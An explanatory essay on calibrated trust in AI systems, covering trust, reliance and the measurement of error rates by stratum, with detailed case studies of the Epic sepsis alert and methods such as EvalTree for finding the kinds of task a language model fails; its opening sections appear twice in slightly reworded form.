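# Calibrated trust in AI systems: how organisations can learn where a system succeeds and fails

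## What calibrated trust is and what must be measured

People have calibrated trust in an AI system when they rely on it as much as its performance on the task warrants. They act on its output where it does the job well, and elsewhere they check the output or do the work another way. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea before today's AI, for autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, which usually worked but gave their operators little warning before they failed. A lawyer who drafts with a language model, or a nurse who receives a computer's alert about a patient, is in much the same position as those operators.

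The difficulty is partly psychological, since people misjudge machines for many reasons, and partly a lack of information. People can't match their reliance on a system to its performance if nobody has measured that performance. An organisation that deploys an AI system therefore needs instrumentation, meaning the tests, logs and monitoring that record how the system behaves before and after release. What the instrumentation has to record follows fairly directly from the definition of calibrated trust.

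### Trust, reliance and capability

Most later work starts from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*, which opens with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also describes a less dramatic failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

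In their account, trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whether or not you check it. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but have no alternative.

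Lee and See described how well trust fits capability using three properties. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the system matches what the system can do. Trust above capability is overtrust. They called trust below capability distrust, though recent writers prefer "undertrust". Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A user who trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and time. With high functional specificity, a user can trust a document tool to extract dates without also trusting it to reconcile accounts. With high temporal specificity, trust changes when the capability does, for instance after a software update.

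A user's trust in a tool can be calibrated on average but wrong for nearly every job. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time on one job and 50% on another, and a user expects it to be right about 90% of the time on both. If the mix of jobs brings the tool's average accuracy to 90%, the user's overall estimate is correct, but the user trusts the tool too little on the first job and far too much on the second. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, therefore defined calibrated trust for one user, one system and one scenario at a time. They reserved "calibrated trust in a system" for cases where trust matches trustworthiness for all users and all scenarios. I doubt any organisation could demonstrate that much, but the definition is right to assess trust for each kind of case.

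## What calibrated trust is and what must be measured

Calibrated trust in an AI system means relying on it as much as its performance on the task warrants. People with calibrated trust act on the system's output where it does the job well, and check the output or do the work another way where it does not. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea before today's AI, for autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, which worked most of the time and gave their operators little warning before they failed. A lawyer who drafts with a language model, or a nurse who receives a computer's alert about a patient, is in much the same position as those operators.

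Trust in AI systems is hard to calibrate, partly because people misjudge machines for various psychological reasons and partly because they lack information. People cannot match their reliance on a system to its performance if nobody has measured that performance. An organisation that deploys an AI system therefore needs instrumentation, meaning the tests, logs and monitoring that record how the system behaves before and after release. What the instrumentation must record follows fairly directly from the definition of calibrated trust.

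### Trust, reliance and capability

Much later work starts from *Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004) that opens with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also describes a less dramatic failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

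Trust, in their account, is an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, with or without checking it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, operators may lack the time to switch on a machine they trust, or may have to use one they distrust because they have no alternative.

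Lee and See described the fit between trust and capability using three properties. Calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. They called trust that exceeds capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, though some recent writers prefer "undertrust" for the second. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A user who trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and a particular time. With high functional specificity, a user can trust a document tool to extract dates without also trusting it to reconcile accounts. With high temporal specificity, trust changes when the capability does, for instance after a software update.

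A user's trust can match a tool's average accuracy and still be wrong for nearly every kind of task. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time on extraction and 50% of the time on reconciliation, and a user expects about 90% on both. If accuracy across the user's work averages 90%, the user's overall estimate is right, but they trust the tool too little on extraction and far too much on reconciliation. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel et al., 2024) therefore defines calibrated trust for one user, one system and one scenario at a time. It counts trust in a system as calibrated overall only when trust matches trustworthiness for all users and all scenarios. Few organisations could demonstrate this, but the definition directs attention to each kind of case.

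Evidence on how to calibrate people's trust is thin. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications that tried to do so. They found that weak measurement often limited what anyone could conclude about an intervention, and that every experiment took place online or in a laboratory rather than in the field.

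### The other meaning of calibration

Machine-learning researchers also use "calibrated" in a different sense, to describe the probabilities that a model attaches to its own outputs. When a calibrated model marks outputs as 80% likely to be right, about 80% of them are right. Neural networks are often not calibrated in this sense, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes, citing work from 2017.

Well-calibrated probabilities can help users, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for calibrated trust. A hospital that knows its software overstates every risk by half can correct for the error and rely on the software sensibly. A system that is right in 90% of cases and marks every output "90%" has perfectly calibrated probabilities, but they don't help users decide which outputs to check. For that, the system's confidence must generally be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones.

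*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), a small preprint on document work in financial services, measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right output carries a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the average on summaries of real company filings was 0.520. Results were better across the tasks overall. When Ahuja required the models to cite sources and state a confidence, the share of output that a person still had to review fell from 100% to 49%, and errors in the final result stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups.

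### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) used these definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They argued that neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of how often people agree with a system can detect these errors.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. One user accepts everything, so she is right in 95% of cases but catches none of the 50 errors. Another rejects 100 outputs, of which 40 are wrong and 60 are right. He agrees with the system less often but catches 80% of its errors, though he also rejects about 6% of its correct outputs. To tell these users apart, an organisation must measure both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams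 (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules for AI in New York's courts, identifies the same two rates and treats catching errors as the more critical.

General warnings are a poor remedy for over-reliance. In a discussion of health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that lowering people's trust may lead them to avoid a system altogether. That would replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

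### When to check

Those definitions judge reliance after the fact, once someone knows which outputs were wrong. A user deciding what to do with a fresh output does not know that, and can only go by how often the system errs on cases of that kind. A group of cases that share a feature, such as a hospital, a task type or a severity of harm, is a stratum (plural strata). For one stratum, let $p$ be the probability that an output is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error that gets through, and $C$ the cost of checking one output. Relying unchecked costs $pL$ on average, so the user should accept the output unchecked when

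$$pL < C.$$

Suppose an error causes a loss of $L = 500$ and a check takes $C = 10$, both in the same unit, such as money or staff time. At an error rate of 4%, the expected loss per unchecked output is 0.04 × 500 = 20. This is more than the 10 a check takes, so the user should check. At 1%, the expected loss is 5, so the user should rely on the output. The threshold error rate is $C/L$, here 2%. Accepting a wrong output is therefore not always a mistake in judgement. A user who rightly leaves a stratum with a 1% error rate unchecked will accept about one wrong output in every hundred, but checking all hundred would take 1,000 to avoid a loss of 500.

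Knowing which stratum an output comes from lowers the combined cost of checking and errors. If half the outputs come from the 4% stratum and half from the 1% stratum, and nobody can tell which is which, the error rate is 2.5% and the expected loss per unchecked output is 12.5, so the best policy is to check everything at a cost of 10 each. Someone who can tell them apart checks only the 4% stratum, which reduces the average cost per output, including expected losses, to 7.5.

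The rule assumes that a check finds every error and that repairs take no time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, drops both assumptions and treats checking as a search in which each further minute has some chance of finding an error, if there is one. In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it, and 600 to deal with one that gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, a well-calibrated worker checks for longer the worse the tool is, and the error rate after checking is 0.85% whatever the tool's own error rate. In this model, a better tool therefore makes the work faster, but it doesn't reduce the rate at which errors get through until its own error rate falls below 0.85%.

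Lijo's model also estimates the time lost when workers misjudge a tool's error rate. A worker who believes that a fairly error-prone tool makes a tenth of the errors it actually makes saves about 12 minutes per task at first, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. These figures come from a model, and Lijo's one experiment tested it on AI reviewers, not on people. Reviewers given an error rate ten times too low let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, while those given the true rate let none through.

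Williams distinguishes errors present in a document, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a controlling precedent that the tool missed. A reader can look up the citation, but nothing in the document shows that a precedent is missing. The only way to find it is to do the research again, which makes $C$ roughly the cost of doing the job without the tool. If that is too much, the organisation can either accept the loss or not use the tool for that task. The inequality only compares checking with not checking, so it doesn't show whether the tool is worth using.

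Organisations tend to tell people to check AI output without giving them the error rates that would show how much checking is needed. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing fabricated material. The policy did not specify how much verification the tool needed for that task.

### How a better average can mean more harm

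In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 are routine and 100 are rare. The old version of a system gets 96% of the routine cases and 50% of the rare ones right, or 91.4% overall. The new version gets 98% and 40% right, or 92.2% overall, so it is an improvement on the usual summary figure. But if an error on a rare case does 20 times the harm of an error on a routine one, the new version does about 18% more harm in total.

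| Kind of case | Cases | Errors, old | Errors, new | Harm per error | Harm, old | Harm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 36 | 18 | 1 | 36 | 18 |
| Rare | 100 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| All | 1,000 | 86 | 78 | | 1,036 | 1,218 |

The new version makes eight fewer errors but causes about 18% more harm. It does worse on rare cases than the previous version did, and a decline like this from one version to the next is called a regression.

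The new version would do more harm even if the factor were much lower than 20. It makes 18 fewer routine errors but 10 more rare ones, so it is more harmful whenever a rare error does more than 1.8 times the harm of a routine one. The mix of cases also matters, because if rare cases made up more than a sixth of the total, the new version would be less accurate even on the plain average. The same update could therefore raise overall accuracy at one hospital and lower it at another.

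Ahuja's preprint reports a case where a model's average score would have given a buyer little reason to expect its poor results on one task. The model scored 0.927 across all tasks, not far below the 0.969 of the best of the four models tested. The task it did poorly on was reconciliation, which means deciding whether a closing balance agrees with a list of transactions and, if not, how far off it is. The model scored 0.319 on reconciliation, while the other three scored above 0.9.

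### What the instrumentation has to reveal

The pattern in the 1,000-case example is visible only with stratified performance, which is reported for each stratum instead of as one average. Functional specificity also requires stratified performance, because users cannot match their trust to a particular function unless its error rate is measured separately. Evaluators must report the severity of errors along with their frequency, because a 2% error rate is more serious when each error costs 10,000 than when it costs 500. Williams adds detectability, the chance that someone catches an error before it does harm, and finds that existing studies of legal AI measure frequency for particular tools but not severity or detectability.

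Organisations also need to know where in the system failures arise, because a failure rate alone is not enough to decide what to do. If the new version fails on 60 of 100 rare cases, the software may be misreading scanned pages, a search step may be fetching the wrong document, or the model may be reasoning badly from the right one. These causes call for different fixes and different changes in how much staff rely on the system. For example, if scanned pages cause all the failures, staff can keep trusting the system with typed ones. Tracing a failure to its source requires records that let someone reconstruct the run, including the input, the instructions and the software version.

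Finally, temporal specificity depends on knowing how versions differ, and totals are not enough to show this either. A fall from 50 right answers to 40 on the rare cases could mean that 10 cases went wrong and nothing else changed, or that 30 went wrong and 20 others became right. Only running both versions on the same cases can show which happened. The difference matters a lot to users who have learnt which cases they can leave to the system.

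Counts of failures in actual use also need to be divided by exposure, which is the amount of use over which the failures were counted, such as tasks run or miles driven. If one version has 12 serious failures in a month over 10,000 tasks, and its successor has 15 in a month over 30,000 tasks, the number of failures rose but the rate fell from 1.2 to 0.5 per thousand tasks. Exposure, like the other measures, has to be counted separately for each stratum, because a million routine tasks provide no evidence about how the system performs on rare ones.

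### How far to believe a measured rate

The 100 rare cases in the example are a sample of all the rare cases the system will ever meet, and another 100 would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true values compatible with the measured one. With a 95% interval, the usual choice, the method used to draw the range captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ cases, a common approximation is

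$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This gives a range of roughly 97% to 99% for the new version's 98% on 900 routine cases, and 30% to 50% for its 40% on 100 rare cases. Whether the update is harmful depends on the accuracy on rare cases, which the test measured less precisely. If that accuracy is really between 30% and 50%, the new version's harm is between about 1,020 and 1,420 units, a range that includes the old version's 1,036. The old version's score is uncertain too. This evidence gives serious reason to suspect a regression, but confirming it would take a significance test and probably more rare cases. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases.

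A run of successes needs the same caution. After $k$ checked outputs without an error, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about $3/k$. Lijo calculates that showing the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold in his example takes 352 checks without an error. The 2% threshold in the simpler rule takes 149. All the checks have to come from the stratum in question, and a new version of the system has to be checked again.

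Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the test itself. Ahuja reports an example in which one answer in the key was wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third that gave the same wrong answer as the key appeared to have a perfect score. Every automatic check on the arithmetic passed, and the error was found because a result looked implausible and prompted a closer look.

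## A hospital sepsis alert tested site by site

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and patients do better the sooner treatment starts, so hospitals have good reason to want software that warns of it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released such a tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers have since tested it at enough of them to show that a single accuracy figure can leave out much about how it performs.

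The first version is a logistic regression. It adds up weighted items from a patient's record, including any antibiotics, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score that reaches it prompts a nurse or doctor to assess the patient. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

### Counting alerts and missed cases

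*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, using a threshold of six. The paper's counts, with the remaining cells filled in by subtraction, were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
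| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model catches, which here was 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 843 of 6,971, or 12%. Staff therefore had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

A nurse needs to know how far to rely on both an alert and the absence of one. A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before the model scored them. It rose to 12% with an alert and fell only to 5.4% without one. Many of the sepsis patients the model flagged were already receiving care. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

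Unlike sensitivity and positive predictive value, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Ahuja applied the same measure to language models' stated confidence. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters and reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan the AUROC was 0.63.

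Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic disputed the findings and objected to the choice of threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Epic also objected to the threshold in a later study that compared several sepsis scores. It said the threshold was several points above the one most of its customers used, which would make alerts later. The threshold does affect the timing of alerts and the number of false alarms, but changing it would not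 have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

### Sicker patients and earlier predictions

Michigan's hospital is a large academic centre with many complicated patients, so its result might not have applied elsewhere. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals using more than 800,000 encounters. The University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients who had several illnesses at once, and more cancer patients, possibly because sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. These features tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects. The pattern is still a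 practical problem, because the model seemed most useful at hospitals where sepsis was rarer.

The alert could also perform poorly in less complicated hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the first version in two county emergency departments. Its sensitivity was 14.7%, its positive predictive value was 7.6%, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

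A warning time of zero minutes raises a problem that sensitivity and AUROC may not show at all. Doctors often suspect sepsis and start to act before the patient meets the formal criteria. They order a blood culture or a lactate test, or begin antibiotics, and these orders go into the record that the model reads. If the score then rises, it may only reflect the doctors' suspicion, a problem evaluators call label leakage.

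Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how the timing of predictions affected the model's measured accuracy. They scored it on three sets of predictions from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 with every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also removed predictions made after the first sign that clinicians had begun to act. On this third set, the model caught 20% of cases and 95% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had acted before the criteria were met in 85% of the sepsis cases, so the third set usually covers the period when an alert could have helped.

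Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Less information of any kind is available early in a stay, and Kamran and colleagues allowed for this by building a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model over the same interval. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in predicting sepsis early, whatever the model. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data Epic's model relied on probably encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

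The evaluation should therefore score predictions made before a doctor's first order separately from those made after it, even when they concern the same patient. Only the earlier predictions can change what the doctor does. A combined average gives the model credit for information staff already have.

Epic replied to this study that other organisations had used the same model in different clinical workflows and had published evidence that it benefited patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). The evidence for this is slim. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) know of only one study in which the model may have improved outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert, but it compared periods before and after the change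 and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff who were paying more attention to sepsis also recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no one's treatment improved.

### The second version, on the same patients

All of those tests examined the first version, which Epic replaced in 2022. More than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, and by then 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had adopted the second version. The second version combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients.

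The best evidence on whether the new version is an improvement comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems where the new version triggered the alerts while the old one kept calculating scores in the background. Because both versions scored the same patients, a change in the mix of patients cannot explain the difference. The new version did better at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

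To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
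| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The thresholds alone are a good reason to test locally. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Emory's staff would face many more alerts at Michigan's threshold of 14.

MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon. The reason is that sepsis was rarer there. If $s$ is sensitivity, $f$ the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert, and $\pi$ the share of patients with sepsis, then

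$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The share of patients with sepsis, $f$, was about 4% at MetroHealth and about 12% at Oregon. If MetroHealth's share had been as high as Oregon's, roughly half of its alerts would have been right. A hospital therefore cannot use another hospital's figure to predict how often its own alerts will be right, even if the model ranks patients equally well at both.

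The last row of the table covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had a blood count for them. Epic advises against using the model's scores then, so the study excluded these patients. But the model gave no usable warning for them, and counting them as missed cases lowers its sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

Two features of the comparison could make the new version look better than it is. The hospitals had tuned it on their own patients, while the old one had fixed weights, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the tuning. The new version was also live, so its alerts may have led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis required both, so an alert could help create a case that then counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that the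 rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which is reassuring, but the label could have gone to different patients without changing the rate. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals depended on them.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was still 0.89, so the model's high AUROC evidently doesn't depend on alerts influencing the diagnosis.

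The new version also performs better before clinicians act. In the four-site study, its AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The results from Mass General Brigham are less clear. Removing predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference, but removing those made after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75. The paper's discussion nevertheless reports no significant decline. Precision rose in the same analysis, so the restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing. I think early prediction is much improved, but the evidence on how well it works is not settled.

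### Averages within a hospital

The AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham pools very different groups of patients. Among those admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75. About two-thirds of all encounters were people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and ranking a septic inpatient above someone with a minor complaint is fairly easy, so including them raises the overall figure. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three common definitions of sepsis, so comparing figures from different studies is risky.

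What counts as one prediction can matter even more. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. When they judged the model once per stay by its highest score, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave about six false alerts for each true one. When they judged it hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly result is closer to what a doctor receiving alerts during a shift experiences.

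Their figures by age also show that a score can rank patients well even when its alert threshold is poorly set. Among patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87, the highest of the three age groups, yet the threshold of 25 caught only 35% of sepsis cases. Among patients over 69, the AUROC was lower, at 0.75, but the same threshold caught 67%. Younger patients with sepsis usually scored higher than young patients without it but still below 25, so a lower threshold for this group would find more cases.

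### Estimating performance when cases are few

Only 54 of the patients under 34 had sepsis, so the 95% confidence interval for that 35% is roughly 22% to 48%. Results for smaller groups can be misleading. Mass General Brigham had one sepsis case among 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics, and the study reports an AUROC of 0.80 for them, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.81. Under another definition, again with one case, the AUROC is 0.04. With a single case, the AUROC is the share of other patients who scored lower than that one woman. The interval is narrow because the method resamples patients already in the data, so it cannot show how different the next septic patient might be.

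Local validation means testing the model on a hospital's own patients, preferably without showing clinicians the scores at first, as Mass General Brigham did. The hospital fixes a definition of sepsis, records the scores, and then counts caught cases, missed cases and false alerts for each ward and for the period before clinicians acted. Staff can use the resulting error rates to decide when checking is worthwhile. Measuring a sensitivity near 60% with a confidence interval of plus or minus five percentage points requires about 370 sepsis cases. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. At that pace, each would need more than three years, and Epic might well have changed the model by then.

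A hospital can't safely rely on another hospital's AUROC. In the four-site study, the interval around each site's AUROC was about one point either way, but the sites differed by up to ten points. If those four were a random sample of hospitals, a rough 95% range for a fifth hospital's AUROC would be about 0.71 to nearly 1.

Statisticians' usual compromise is partial pooling, which combines a hospital's own result with the average from others. Let $x$ be the local estimate and $m$ the average elsewhere. The pooled estimate is

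$$wx + (1-w)m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\tau$ is how much hospitals truly differ (as a standard deviation) and $\sigma$ is the sampling error of the local estimate. Suppose a small hospital's model catches 8 of 20 cases, or 40%, while similar hospitals average 60% and truly differ by about 10 points. The sampling error with 20 cases is about 11 points, so $w$ is 0.45 and the pooled estimate is 51%. Its interval is about 36% to 65%, compared with 19% to 61% from the local data alone. If the hospital had 200 cases and still caught 40%, $w$ would be 0.89 and the estimate 42%. The local evidence takes over as it accumulates.

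Hospitals need to exchange only summary figures to pool their results. In the four-site study, each site analysed its own patients and shared no patient data. But pooling assumes that the hospital resembles the others, and Lyons and colleagues' results show why a cancer centre should not pool its results with those of community hospitals. Pooling also moves the estimate for a hospital where the model really is failing towards the average, so managers should look at the raw count of missed cases as well.

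### Agreeing on the tests before the model changes

The four-site comparison of the two versions appeared in February 2026, more than three years after Epic released the second. Hospitals that switched before then had to rely on the vendor's figures or their own tests, if they had either.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, lets developers do part of this work earlier. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, the developer of an AI-enabled device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can later make the changes it describes without submitting a new application for each one.

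A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining the model each year on recent patients, and specifies whether they will apply everywhere or vary by site. The second, the protocol, sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and the criteria the new version must meet. The developer should not release a version under the plan if it fails these criteria. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control those risks.

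A useful protocol for a sepsis alert would reserve patients from each type of hospital for testing, run the old and new versions on all of them, and count only predictions made before the first clinical order. It might then use a non-inferiority test requiring that sensitivity in emergency departments, wards and intensive care fall by no more than two points. Setting this criterion in advance prevents the developer from choosing the most favourable definition, threshold or time window after seeing the results. The FDA's procedure covers only products that go through its device review, but a hospital could write the same requirements into its contract with any vendor.

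## Finding the kinds of task a language model fails

Before a company that gives its staff a language model can report stratified performance, it has to find groups of requests on which the model fails unusually often. A hospital that tests a sepsis alert knows most of its strata in advance, because its records list each patient's ward, age and time of arrival. The company's staff may ask the model to summarise a contract, repair a spreadsheet formula or draft a letter to a regulator, and every request arrives as free text, without similar records to sort it by.

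Machine-learning researchers call this slice discovery (a "slice" is a stratum). The early tools worked on tables. Slice Finder, described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), looks for combinations of column values where a model does badly, such as patients over 70 who arrived at night. *AutoSlicer* (2022) runs a similar search, but skips groups below a minimum size and keeps only those that pass a significance test.

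Images and free text have no such columns. *Domino* (2022) therefore first turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases get similar lists. It then clusters the cases using both the embeddings and the model's errors, so that failures tend to end up in the same clusters. Embeddings of images can be compared directly with embeddings of text, so Domino can find a phrase that describes each cluster. It needs only a model's outputs, so customers can use it on a model whose inner workings they cannot see.

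### A tree of skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the kinds of task a language model fails. One example tests GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The model correctly answered 75.1% of the problems that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that involved analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. The method finds such groups of problems by building a tree in four steps.

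1. A language model reads each problem with its correct solution and writes a phrase describing the skill it requires.
2. A second model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the problems into between two and ten groups with similar skills, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly. It then divides each group in the same way, and stops when no division separates the problems any better.
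4. A language model names each group by summarising the skills of the groups below it.

EvalTree then searches the tree from the top for groups where the tested model's accuracy is reliably below a threshold $\tau$, which the user chooses. If the model gets $k$ of a group's $n$ problems right, the test calculates how often a model with a true accuracy of $\tau$ would do that badly or worse:

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\tau^i (1-\tau)^{n-i}.$$

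The group counts as weak if this probability is below 5%. With a threshold of 60% and a group of 50 problems, the probability is 3.1% for 23 right answers and 5.7% for 24, so the group is weak if it has 23 or fewer right answers.

A weak group may contain subgroups that the model handles well. If a model is poor at algebra overall because it fails at abstract algebra, a warning about all algebra would make users distrust it on simple sums too. EvalTree therefore reports a group only if all its immediate subgroups with at least 20 problems are also weak. Otherwise it continues down the tree.

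Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff uses a language model to identify what 50 failures have in common, given 50 successes for comparison. QualEval lists about 20 skills and assigns each problem to two of them. The researchers built the lists of weaknesses from 4,000 MATH problems and checked them on another 1,000, using two models with 8 billion parameters. They did the same with 10,000 real requests to chatbots. On the new problems and requests, the models did worse in the areas EvalTree picked out than in those the other methods picked out. The comparison slightly overstates how well all three methods work, because it uses whichever threshold gave the lowest score on the test problems.

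Nobody can tell from real results whether a list of weaknesses is complete, so Zeng and colleagues also generated results for an imaginary model with ten weaknesses they had chosen. EvalTree recovered these weaknesses better than the other methods at most list lengths. In a third experiment, they wrote extra training problems for a real model. Training on problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found raised the model's MATH score 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics problems.

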